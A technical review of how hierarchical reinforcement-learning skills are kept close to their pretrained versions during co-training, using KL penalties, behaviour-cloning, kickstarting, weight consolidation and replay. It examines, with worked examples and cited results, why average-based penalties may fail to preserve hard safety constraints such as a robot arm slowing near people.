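# Keeping fine-tuned skills close to their pretrained versions with KL, behaviour-cloning and weight-consolidation penalties, and whether hard constraints survive

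## Planners, skills and why they are tuned together

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains robots and other agents for long tasks by splitting control between two levels. A high-level policy, the planner, decides what to do next, and low-level policies, the skills, carry it out. Engineers usually train the skills first, on simpler tasks or recorded data. Later they may tune the planner and skills together on the target task, which is known as co-training. Tuning can make a skill worse at things it already did well, so engineers often add an anchor, a penalty or limit that keeps each skill close to its pretrained version, the reference skill.

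The common penalties limit either the average difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained skills' action probabilities or the average change to the network's parameters, weighted by their importance. Some rules in robotics allow no exceptions, and limiting an average may not stop a skill from breaking them.

### States, policies and skills

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The action also affects which state comes next. A policy, in the notation of Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a function π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return:

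J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many runs.

A skill is a policy with a narrower job and an extra input, a code z. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write such a policy as π(a|s,z). Different values of z might make a robot arm reach or grasp. According to the paper, pretraining skills gives the agent a better action space, because the planner can choose among useful behaviours and leave the motor commands to the skill.

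*Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple hierarchy. The planner picks one of six skills based on the state and keeps it for a random 5 to 15 steps, during which the skill alone produces the motor commands. In other designs, the planner gives a single low-level controller a target, such as an image of the scene to bring about or a short motion to follow. The target then takes the place of z.

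### Why designers tune the skills too

When Li and colleagues introduced HiPPO (Hierarchical Proximal Policy Optimization), most methods froze the skills on a new task and trained only a new planner on top. They argued that frozen skills speed up early learning but can considerably limit final performance, because the planner can only recombine what the skills already do. HiPPO updates the planner and the skills at the same time.

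One of Li and colleagues' experiments bears directly on safety. They took six pretrained skills for simulated snake-like and four-legged robots, which had originally been rewarded for travelling as far as possible, and hence for moving quickly. The new task was to gather apples and avoid bombs, with an added penalty on the speed of the robot's centre of mass, which they describe as a preference for caution. A planner that only chooses among six fast skills cannot produce a slow one. Training a planner over fixed skills worked about as well at first as tuning the planner and skills together, but joint tuning reached a higher final return. The evidence is a set of learning curves over five random seeds, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size. It does show that tuning can make a skill more careful, and that holding these skills tightly to their pretrained speed would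 have worked against the designers' aim.

*InfCoiL* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain in simulated humanoids trained to move objects on text instructions. A planner generates short stretches of motion, and a controller tracks them. An episode succeeded if both the pelvis and the object ended within 0.3 metres of their goals.

| What the designers tuned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither level | 56.09% |
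| Planner only | 56.98% |
| Controller only | 73.37% |
| Both, in alternation | 81.19% |

Extra training time does not explain the last row. When Zou and colleagues gave the controller alone the same total number of controller updates, success fell to 71.99%. They attribute the weak second row to the frozen controller's narrow range of executable plans, which leaves a planner that tries anything new with little useful feedback. *H^2MARL* (2026), a method for whole-body control of humanoid robots, gives a related reason for tuning both levels: the planner's outputs keep shifting as it learns, so a frozen controller gradually becomes mismatched to them.

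*Beyond Flat Policies* (2026) freezes the planner of a robot manipulation system and tunes only the low-level executor. Tuning both together is difficult because every planner update changes the subgoals the executor has adapted to. When the reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, it is also hard to tell whether the plan or the execution was at fault.

Tuning a skill to its planner can also make the skill worse at following other subgoals. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot-arm controller trained on demonstrations with one trained on an equal amount of data from the hierarchy's own successful runs. With the original planner, the new controller raised the average number of tasks completed in a row from 2.69 to 2.86, and retraining the planner as well raised it to 2.89. But when both controllers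 were given subgoals from expert data, the new one succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the one trained on demonstrations. Anchoring a skill to its pretrained version is meant to limit this kind of loss.

An anchor can preserve the original skill and still leave the new task unsolved. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) started with a skill that places one cube and tried to get it to stack several. Fine-tuning without an anchor destroyed the skill, and the robot completed no episodes, even with one cube. With an anchor, it kept a 98% success rate on one cube but reached only 3% on three. Freezing the skill and training a second network to edit its inputs and outputs gave 100% on three cubes. Mattes and colleagues point out that their anchor penalised every deviation from the skill equally, whereas the edits could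 leave some channels unchanged and completely override others. There is a good case for tuning skills, but it does not hold for every task, and success on the old task is weak evidence that the anchor penalises the right deviations.

### Hard constraints and expected-cost constraints

Suppose a robot arm in a workshop has a "place" skill, which sets an object down on a shelf or bench. The arm must never move fast when a person is within reach. During pretraining, a person was within reach in only 1 in 10,000 states. In those states, the reference skill has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a motion that is too fast. A planner now calls the skill on a new task, and the designers tune both.

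The rule is a hard constraint, one that must hold in every state and at every step. To write it down, designers define a cost C for each step. In the workshop C is 1 if the arm moves too fast with a person in reach and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues state the hard form as

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w  at every step of every run

where w is the largest cost the designers will accept in one step, here zero. They give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A good record on earlier glasses does nothing for the one that falls. Zhao and colleagues also separate methods that promise safety only once training has converged from those that promise it throughout. The difference matters if the arm learns on the workshop floor, since every intermediate version of the skill then has to obey the rule.

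Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement, the expected-cost constraint:

E[ C₀ + γ·C₁ + γ²·C₂ + … ] ≤ d

The budget d caps the average total cost, so it tolerates some violations. A simple version for the arm is a budget of one violation per 1,000 steps. If tuning makes the skill move too fast whenever a person is near, and people are near as rarely as before, the arm breaks the rule on 1 step in 10,000. It stays well within the budget but violates the hard constraint every time the constraint applies.

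Tetteh and Fleming (2026) apply the same arithmetic to whole episodes in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A policy with a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It meets a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They also found this pattern in trained policies. Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for expected-cost constraints, had a mean cost of 19 on a simulated navigation task with the same budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

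It also matters where the average starts. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that low costs early in a run can offset high costs later, and that safe trajectories can offset dangerous ones. A robot that has just entered a crowded area may therefore face an unacceptable risk of collision from then on, even though its expected cost measured from deployment is within the limit. They propose limiting the expected remaining cost after every history the policy can reach. This prevents low expected costs in one situation from offsetting high ones in another, but the limit still applies to an expectation, and a positive limit still allows violations.

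The hard and average forms of the constraint are equivalent when costs cannot be negative and the budget is exactly zero, because any violation with positive probability would raise the average cost above zero. Any budget above zero, however small, permits some violations.

### KL divergence in two directions

Anchoring a skill requires measuring how far it has moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log ratio of one nat means that an action is about 2.7 times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

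The result depends on whose actions do the averaging. Write π for the tuned skill and π₀ for the reference skill. Reverse KL averages over the tuned skill's own actions:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

It grows when the tuned skill often does things the reference rarely did. Forward KL averages over the reference's actions:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) · ln[ π₀(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

Forward KL grows when the tuned skill stops doing things the reference did. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) spells out the convention behind the names "forward" and "reverse". Training changes one distribution while the other stays fixed, and forward KL puts the fixed one first.

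Reverse KL is more sensitive to new behaviour, and forward KL to lost behaviour. Suppose that in some state the reference skill approaches the shelf from the left or the right with equal probability, and tuning changes the split to 99 to 1. Forward KL is then about 1.61 nats and reverse KL about 0.64. If the tuned skill never approached from the right, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only 0.69. If tuning instead changed a 99 to 1 split to an even one, the first two figures would swap, with reverse KL at 1.61 nats and forward KL at 0.64.

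The choice between forward and reverse KL often depends on which samples are available. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL for language models because its training data come from the reference policy, and an unbiased estimate of the forward KL gradient needs samples from that policy. Reverse KL is averaged over the policy being trained. For a robot, forward KL therefore suits a stored set of the reference policy's actions, while reverse KL suits fresh runs of the tuned skill. The direction can also affect task performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the language model's outputs more varied than was useful. That result does not show which direction suits a safety rule.

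Both formulas describe a single state. An anchor gives one number for a whole skill by averaging over many states, so someone has to choose which states to include. The natural weights come from a policy's visitation distribution, which is how often the policy meets each state. Under the pretraining distribution, all the workshop states near a person have a combined weight of 1 in 10,000.

### Four anchors compared

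Most anchors are penalties in the training objective, which becomes J(π) minus β times a measure of departure from the pretrained skill, where β sets the penalty's strength. A trust region instead limits how far a single update may move the policy. Li and colleagues describe two well-known versions, neither of which measures departure from the pretrained skill. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips the ratio of their action probabilities.

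Zou and colleagues' training objective for their planner clips the probability ratio between the current planner and the version that produced the latest data. It also has an optional KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the pretrained planner, but they set its weight to zero in their reported experiments. Clipping kept each update small, but no term pulled the planner back towards its pretrained version.

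The table lists four anchors for skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) differs from the other three because it penalises changes to the network's weights and does not use actions during tuning.

| Anchor | What it compares | States it averages over | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, usually reverse | Action probabilities of the tuned and reference skills | States the tuned skill visits on the new task | The reference skill |
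| Behaviour-cloning loss | The tuned skill's actions and the reference's actions | Stored states, often from pretraining | The reference skill |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Each network weight and its old value, scaled by estimated importance | None during tuning; the importance estimates average over earlier states | The pretrained weights |
| Trust region | Action probabilities before and after one update | States in the latest batch of experience | The policy just before the update |

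## KL penalties that tie planner and skills to learned priors

A KL penalty needs a reference distribution, and a hierarchy can have one at each level. The planner's reference is a skill prior, a learned distribution over the skills that suit a given state. The skill's reference is an action prior, a distribution over actions given the state and the chosen skill. Two earlier methods cover the main designs. SPiRL uses a KL penalty to keep the planner close to its prior and leaves the skills frozen. Skill-Critic fine-tunes both the planner and the skills, with a KL penalty keeping each close to its own prior.

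### SPiRL: an anchored planner over frozen skills

A large library of skills can slow learning because the planner has more options to try, most of them pointless in any one state. A robot holding a kettle by the handle, for example, should probably try lifting it before it tries sweeping. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) proposed SPiRL (Skill-Prior RL), which learns such preferences from recorded behaviour.

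The recordings need no rewards or task labels. SPiRL takes stretches of H consecutive actions from them and treats each stretch as a skill. An encoder network compresses the stretch into a code z of ten numbers, and a decoder network turns the code back into H actions. The training loss penalises reconstruction errors and codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. A third network, the skill prior p(z|s), learns to predict the code from the state in which the stretch began. Its loss is a KL divergence averaged over the encoder's codes, so the prior must give some probability to every skill recorded in that kind of state.

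On a new task SPiRL freezes the decoder and trains only the planner, π(z|s). The planner picks a code, the robot carries out the H decoded actions, and the planner picks again. Its objective is

J = E[ Σ ( R(s,z) − α · KL( π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s) ) ) ]

where R is the total reward over the H steps and α, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a reverse KL. Pertsch and colleagues obtained it by changing one term in Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that gives policies a bonus for staying random. That bonus is equivalent to a penalty on divergence from a uniform distribution, and they replaced the uniform distribution with the skill prior.

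A good value of α depends on the scale of the rewards, so it is awkward to choose by hand. In SPiRL, the designer instead chooses a target divergence δ, and training raises α when the measured divergence is above δ and lowers it when the divergence is below. Pertsch and colleagues set δ to 1 for a maze and to 5 for two robot-arm tasks. Their derivation starts by requiring KL ≤ δ at every step. In practice, though, the method uses one α for all states and updates it from an average over sampled data, so it controls only the average divergence, and small divergences in some states can offset a large one in another.

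The penalty clearly helped with learning. The maze experiment used 85,000 recorded trajectories through small random mazes, then tested in a maze four times larger with a reward only at the goal. SPiRL reached the goal and none of the competing methods did. When Pertsch and colleagues started the planner from the skill prior but trained it without the penalty, it quickly moved away from the prior and learned much more slowly, so a good starting point was not enough.

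They ran into a different problem when they kept the penalty but started the planner from random weights. Training could settle on a policy that matched the prior closely in a small region of the state space and never explored beyond it. An agent can keep its average divergence low by staying in states where it easily matches the prior, so a low average doesn't show how closely it would match the prior elsewhere.

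Pertsch and colleagues suggest that skill priors could help in safety-critical settings such as driving by steering exploration towards skills that do not endanger anyone. But no penalty on the planner can make SPiRL reliably follow a rule like the workshop one, because its standard decoder does not observe the state. If a person comes within reach just after the planner has picked a code, the arm still carries out the rest of the H actions. Pertsch and colleagues tested a decoder that takes the state into account when a skill begins, but found that it could make learning on the new task less stable.

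### Skill-Critic: an anchor on the skill as well

*Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2023) keeps SPiRL's skill prior and planner penalty but also lets the skills change, to overcome the limits of frozen skills.

Their decoder observes the current state at every step, along with the number of steps since the skill began, so a skill can react to events while it is running. For each state and code it outputs one action, g(s,z). A single action makes a poor reference for a KL penalty, because the divergence would be infinite for any skill that spreads its probability over other actions. Hao and colleagues therefore put a Gaussian distribution around it:

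p(a|s,z) = Normal( g(s,z), σ² )

This is the action prior. Its centre comes from the recordings, but the designer chooses its width, σ. The tuned skill π(a|s,z) starts from the decoder, and training then pursues two objectives:

Planner: maximise E[ Σ ( R(s,z) − α₁ · KL( π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s) ) ) ], summed over the moments when a skill begins

Skill: maximise E[ Σ ( r(s,a) − α₂ · KL( π(a|s,z) ‖ p(a|s,z) ) ) ], summed over every step

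Both discount future terms. The skill has its own temperature, α₂, and target divergence, and training adjusts α₂ until the average divergence from the action prior equals the target.

Training alternates between the planner and the skill, updating one while the other is held fixed. Updating the planner is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose actions are codes, and updating the skill is one whose state includes the current code. Hao and colleagues first trained the planner alone for a million steps in the mazes and 500,000 in the robot-arm tasks. They skipped this warm-up for racing, where training the planner alone brought no improvement. They acknowledge that alternating does not guarantee the best combination of planner and skill.

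The two levels also share value estimates, which are predictions of future reward. When a skill ends, the estimate used to train it draws on the planner's estimate. The planner discounts the future once per skill instead of once per step, so distant rewards count for more. Hao and colleagues removed this link in one of the mazes. The agent had already spent a million steps learning to reach the goal, but with further training it eventually became unable to find it. The KL penalties were still in the objective, so anchoring both levels did not protect this ability once the signal for improving the skill was poor.

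### How the total divergence splits between the levels

People near a robot are affected by its actions, whichever code the planner used to produce them. The overall probability of an action is a mixture over codes, π(a|s) = Σ π(z|s) π(a|s,z), and its KL divergence from the reference mixture is usually hard to compute. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, used an upper bound instead. With π₀ for the reference at each level, it is

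KL( π(a|s) ‖ π₀(a|s) ) ≤ KL( π(z|s) ‖ π₀(z|s) ) + E[ KL( π(a|s,z) ‖ π₀(a|s,z) ) ]

where the average E is over codes drawn from the current planner, π(z|s).

For any pair of code and action, the log ratio of tuned to reference probability is the log ratio for the code plus the log ratio for the action given that code. Averaging this sum over the tuned hierarchy gives the right-hand side, which is the exact divergence between the joint distributions of codes and actions. Discarding the code cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the actions alone is equal or smaller. *P3* (2026), which applies the same split to successive versions of a robot policy, shows that the two divergences are equal exactly when, for each action, the ratio of the two joint probabilities is the same whichever code led to it.

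The bound can be loose. If tuning swaps the meanings of two codes and the planner swaps how often it uses them, the robot behaves exactly as before, but both terms on the right are positive. The bound then overstates the change, which errs on the cautious side for a designer who wants to limit it.

In SPiRL, the second term is zero. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) describe sharing one skill between the policy and its reference as a hard constraint that forces this term to zero. The constraint limits how far the skill can change, but it does not ensure that the skill obeyed a safety rule to begin with. They also point out that the planner's term penalizes every bit of information the planner sends to the skill, which encourages the skill to depend on the planner as little as possible.

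In some tasks, the second term has to be positive. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to targets, then put it in a corridor with a gap to jump. Jumping was a new skill, and they found it critical to let the low-level policy diverge from its reference.

The second term weights each skill by how often the current planner selects it. Suppose the workshop planner calls "place" in 1 of every 1,000 decisions on the new task, and tuning moves that skill 8 nats from its reference. The change adds only 0.008 nats to the average. A code that the planner never calls adds nothing, but its skill can still change, because one network usually produces the actions for all codes and updates for frequently used skills also alter the rest. If the planner later calls "place" more often, the low divergence recorded earlier mostly describes other skills. The average over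 states has the same weakness, since training counts only the states that the current hierarchy visits.

An action prior can also lack the information that a rule depends on. In *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) proved that adding inputs to a prior can only increase how much its inputs shift between the old task and the new one, while removing inputs reduces how much behaviour it can capture. The workshop arm's prior needs the person's position to behave differently when someone is near, but with that input it may face combinations of person, shelf and object that the recordings never included.

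### What the temperature controls

A choice with a single step shows what a penalised policy converges to. Let A(a) be the advantage of action a, meaning how much more reward it brings than the reference policy does on average. The policy should maximise

Σ π(a)·A(a) − α · Σ π(a)·ln[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

with the probabilities adding up to one. Let λ be the multiplier for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

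A(a) − α · ln[ π(a) / π₀(a) ] − α − λ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp( A(a)/α ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best penalised policy is the reference reweighted by the exponential of advantage over temperature. Tirumala and colleagues give the same form for tasks with many steps. There the advantage becomes Q*(s,a) − V*(s), the value of the action minus the value of the state, and both values include future penalties as well as future rewards.

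The temperature α sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference approaches a shelf from the left and the right equally often, and going left earns one more unit of reward, the optimal policy goes left 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.3% of the time at α = 0.2. As α grows, the policy returns to the reference, and as α approaches zero, it almost always takes the best action.

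An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any temperature. A Gaussian action prior, however, gives some probability to every action, so Skill-Critic's penalty discourages some motions without ruling any out. The workshop reference chooses a motion that is too fast with probability one in a million. For the optimal policy to choose fast and slow motions equally often, the fast ones need an advantage of α ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8α. Whether the rule survives therefore depends on how much the new task rewards speed relative to the temperature α.

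In target-divergence tuning, the designer sets a target divergence, and training adjusts α, the weight of the KL penalty relative to reward. If the policy's average divergence from the reference is below the target, training lowers α until the divergence reaches the target or the penalty vanishes. Training therefore tends to move the policy as far from the reference as the target allows. The same α applies in every state, so a divergence of one nat is penalised equally beside a person and in an empty room.

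The exponential form is still used for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. *VLAW* (2026) derives its policy update from this formula and implements it as weighted imitation, in which actions with a higher advantage count for more. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related form, penalising the KL divergence from a Gaussian centred on the policy's currently preferred action. The optimal update blends that Gaussian with the previous policy and reweights the result by exponentiated value. The penalty makes the robot tolerant of small variations in movement, but it does not anchor the policy to its pretrained version, because the Gaussian moves with the preferred action and the pretrained policy does not appear in the formula.

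### Skill-Critic's results on speed and wall contact

Hao and colleagues tested the method on one corner of a track in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing simulator. The game's built-in controller, deliberately set to drive slowly, supplied 40,000 recordings. The agent then had 60 seconds per attempt and earned one point for every step after it passed the finish, so it could score more only by finishing sooner.

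| Driver | What training changed | Finish time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | Nothing; hand-written rules | 26.1 |
| Skill-Critic | Planner and skill | 27.2 ± 0.6 |
| ReSkill | Planner, plus a correction added to a frozen skill | 29.9 ± 0.2 |
| SPiRL | Planner only | 36.4 ± 0.9 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | One policy, trained from scratch | 56.8 ± 2.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, then Soft Actor-Critic | One policy, started from the recordings | 59.6 ± 0.7 |

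Skill-Critic learned from a controller driving slowly. It finished about nine seconds ahead of SPiRL and came close to the same controller driving at full speed.

Hao and colleagues also recorded how long the car touched the wall in each attempt. SPiRL's car kept colliding with it, which they attribute to skills learned at low speed that could not produce the manoeuvres needed at racing speed. Skill-Critic and ReSkill both reduced contact with the wall. By this measure SPiRL's frozen skills were less safe, and an anchor strong enough to hold the skills at their pretrained behaviour would have kept the car crashing.

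This is good evidence against treating the pretrained skill as the safe option, but weaker evidence about hard constraints. The reward had no term for wall contact, which probably fell because hitting a wall slows the car. If scraping along the wall had saved half a second on a corner, the same objective would have favoured scraping. Hao and colleagues report average contact over runs as an indicator of the car's stability. They did not set a limit on it or test any hard constraint.

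Experiments in a maze with diagonal passages tested the anchor, using three random seeds. The recordings contained only movements at right angles, so the agent had to learn diagonal movement without forgetting how to get through a maze. When a uniform distribution replaced the action prior, the agent explored poorly. A narrow prior (log σ = −5) kept the skill too close to its pretrained version to improve, while a wide one (log σ = −1) let the agent forget its pretrained skills. A value of −3 worked well.

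When the tuned skill and the prior are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, shifting the mean action by a distance d gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²) nats. If the logarithms are natural, a shift of 0.1 in one action coordinate gives about 110 nats at log σ = −5, 2 nats at −3 and 0.04 nats at −1. A divergence in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing σ. The designer also sets a single σ for all states, although the safe margin of error may be centimetres in open space and almost zero next to a hand.

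In the same maze, Hao and colleagues varied the skill's target divergence. The measured divergence stayed below the target for roughly the first 200,000 steps, then settled at it. Rewards increased with the target. Within the range tested, a designer tuning the target for task performance would therefore keep raising it, which loosens the skill's tie to its prior.

### Anchors in systems from 2025 and 2026

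Freezing the skills is still common. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the typical method for skills learned from recordings as training the low level by behaviour cloning, then optimising the planner. *Robotic Long-Horizon Manipulation with Bayesian Non-parametric Skill Priors* (2025) gives SPiRL a more flexible skill prior, but keeps the KL term on the planner and leaves the decoder fixed. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a more varied set of skills, then freezes them and learns a planner over them.

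Other designs freeze the planner and tune the level below it. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) pretrains both levels on videos without action labels, then freezes the planner and fine-tunes the low-level policy on labelled robot data. *Beyond Flat Policies* first trains its VLA executor by imitation to follow subgoals, then fine-tunes it with reinforcement learning while the planner stays frozen. The reinforcement learning loss has no KL term towards the imitation-trained executor and relies on clipping alone, as does the planner training of Zou and colleagues.

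Systems that tune both levels often rely on training data to keep the skill from drifting. Grislain and colleagues add the hierarchy's successful runs to the existing dataset and retrain both levels on the result. *NS-VLA* (2026) trains a classifier that decides when to move on to the next instruction, together with a low-level policy that carries out the current one. The low-level policy imitates a fixed mix of the robot's successful runs and expert demonstrations. After training, the designers keep whichever version, including the starting one, has the highest success rate on validation tasks, so the chosen policy cannot score below its starting point on those tasks. It can still respond worse in a rare state if success elsewhere makes up for it.

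*τ0-VLA* (2026) protects pretrained knowledge by controlling which parts of the network can change while its low-level policy is trained. At first, errors in the robot's actions update only the part that produces actions, not the pretrained vision-language part. A second stage lets these errors update both parts but keeps general image and text data in the training mix. The final stage fine-tunes the policy on a small set of demonstrations for each task.

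VLA models without a separate planner allow more direct tests of the KL term, and the results disagree. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) fine-tunes a navigation policy with the KL weight at zero, relying on clipping and on freezing much of the network. In its ablation, removing the penalty improved performance. The paper suggests that this let the policy adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in the pretraining data. Pretraining also gives the least assurance of safe behaviour in those situations, so removing the penalty could help or harm there, and a higher overall score does not show which.

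Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear benefit from a temporary penalty. They used PPO to fine-tune OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on simulated manipulation tasks. One variant added a forward KL penalty towards a frozen model trained on 2,000 demonstrations, and another added a behaviour-cloning loss on those demonstrations. The KL was measured in states that the tuned policy visited.

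| Method | Training steps | Success on familiar conditions | Success on changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no reinforcement learning | None | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO started from the reference model | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with behaviour-cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

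PPO with the KL penalty performed about as well after one million steps as PPO without it did after two million. Most configurations had only two training seeds, so the gap between the last two methods at one million steps (93% against 91%) is less certain than the lead both have over plain PPO. The penalised policy started from an earlier, weaker version of OpenVLA rather than from the reference model, so at first the penalty pulled the policy towards a stronger model more than it kept it close to its starting behaviour.

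Poyarkov and colleagues held the KL penalty toward the teacher constant for 100,000 steps, reduced it steadily over the next 200,000 and trained without it for the remaining 700,000. Much of the policy's learning speed came from the KL term, but for most of training nothing in the objective kept the policy near the teacher.

*RL Token* (2026) keeps the connection for longer. Its VLA model proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small second network learns to improve the proposal through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from it. During training, the second network sometimes receives zeros instead of the proposal, because otherwise it may just copy it. The second network therefore edits the VLA model's behaviour locally, and the size of the edit again depends on the balance between the penalty and the estimated value of the new actions.

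## Behaviour-cloning losses and replay of earlier states

Most of the KL penalties described so far apply only in states the tuned policy visits, so they cannot stop a skill from getting worse in states the policy no longer visits. One remedy is to store states from pretraining and keep training the skill to act in them as it did before fine-tuning.

### Two losses that imitate the reference skill

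Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, write the two main imitation losses in almost the same way:

Behaviour cloning: L = E[ KL( π₀(a|s) ‖ π(a|s) ) ], with s drawn from a stored buffer

Kickstarting: L = E[ KL( π₀(a|s) ‖ π(a|s) ) ], with s drawn from the tuned skill's own runs

The buffer holds states from pretraining, along with the reference skill's outputs in them. Behaviour cloning and kickstarting both use forward KL, so they mainly penalise the tuned skill for giving low probability to actions the reference favours. They differ only in the states they average over. Behaviour cloning still applies to a stored state if the tuned skill never returns to it, but not to states outside the buffer. Kickstarting applies to every new state the skill reaches, including those absent from pretraining, but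 stops applying to states the skill no longer visits.

Some buffers hold a single recorded action a* for each state instead of the reference's full output. The cloning loss is then the average of −ln π(a*|s). If the reference chose the recorded actions, this loss equals the forward KL on average, apart from a constant that tuning cannot change. But one action carries less information than a whole distribution, and Poyarkov and colleagues suggest this as a reason their KL penalty did better than cloning on demonstrations.

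Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the second loss to speed up the training of a new agent by using an older agent as its teacher. They wanted the loss's weight to fall to zero eventually so that the new agent would be free to pursue reward. On a suite of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, the weight was almost negligible after 2 billion steps, and the new agent eventually scored 56.9 against its teacher's 39.7. If a designer copies this schedule for a skill, no penalty keeps the skill close to its pretrained version by the end of training. There is little reason to keep a penalty for the sake of performance. Poyarkov and colleagues got lower success rates when they held their KL weight constant than when they removed it, with 86% instead of 93% on familiar conditions and 75% instead of 77% on changed ones.

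In kickstarting, each update to the skill changes which states the skill visits, and so changes the states over which the loss is averaged. The usual update ignores this effect. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) proves that such updates are not the gradient of any loss function, and that training can oscillate as a result.

### Replaying old experience

Episodic replay stores each experience as a state, action, reward and next state. Training then applies the ordinary reinforcement learning loss to old and new experiences together. This loss does not penalise the skill for departing from the old action, so the skill will change if the value estimates are higher for a different one. If the old rewards included no penalty for moving fast near a person, replaying them does not train the workshop arm to stay slow.

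Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, combined replay with cloning in a method called CLEAR. Half of each training batch is new experience and half is old, and a forward KL term on the old half pulls the network towards the policy that produced each record. They trained an agent on three tasks in a repeating cycle. On one task, its average score over all of training was 18.0 without replay, 28.7 with replay, and 31.4 with both replay and the cloning terms. A separate network trained on that task alone scored 29.2. Most of the protection came from replay. Cutting the buffer from 50 million records to 5 million made almost no difference.

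This kind of replay needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. PPO, which many robot projects use for fine-tuning, learns from fresh runs and can become unstable when trained on old ones. A cloning loss avoids this problem because it is ordinary supervised learning.

### Abilities that disappear before they are needed

Wołczyk and colleagues studied a kind of forgetting that can badly hurt performance on the new task itself. The agent can reach some states only after it has learned to handle earlier ones, so at first all its training data come from the early states. Because the same network controls behaviour in every state, training on these data can overwrite a pretrained ability that the agent will need later. The agent then has to relearn it.

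They identify two situations in which this happens:

- In a **state coverage gap**, the pretrained policy handles the later states well but has never learned the early ones.
- In an **imperfect cloning gap**, the pretrained policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that could handle both. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the later states.

Even a policy with two parameters can forget a pretrained skill during fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. They pretrained the policy only on the walk home. The further away the apple was, the more the agent forgot how to return while it learned to reach the apple.

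Their largest experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game whose layout changes every time. The policy was pretrained to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the game well, from 115 billion recorded steps. It rarely got past the first level, so the experiment had an imperfect cloning gap.

| Method | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no tuning | 5,218 |
| Training from scratch | 776 |
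| Fine-tuning, no anchor | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behaviour cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Fine-tuning without an anchor destroyed most of the policy's abilities. Kickstarting doubled the pretrained policy's score, which had been the best result for a neural network. The reference policy already behaved much like the expert in the states the agent was visiting, so imitating it there was useful. The loss also continued to apply as the agent reached deeper levels.

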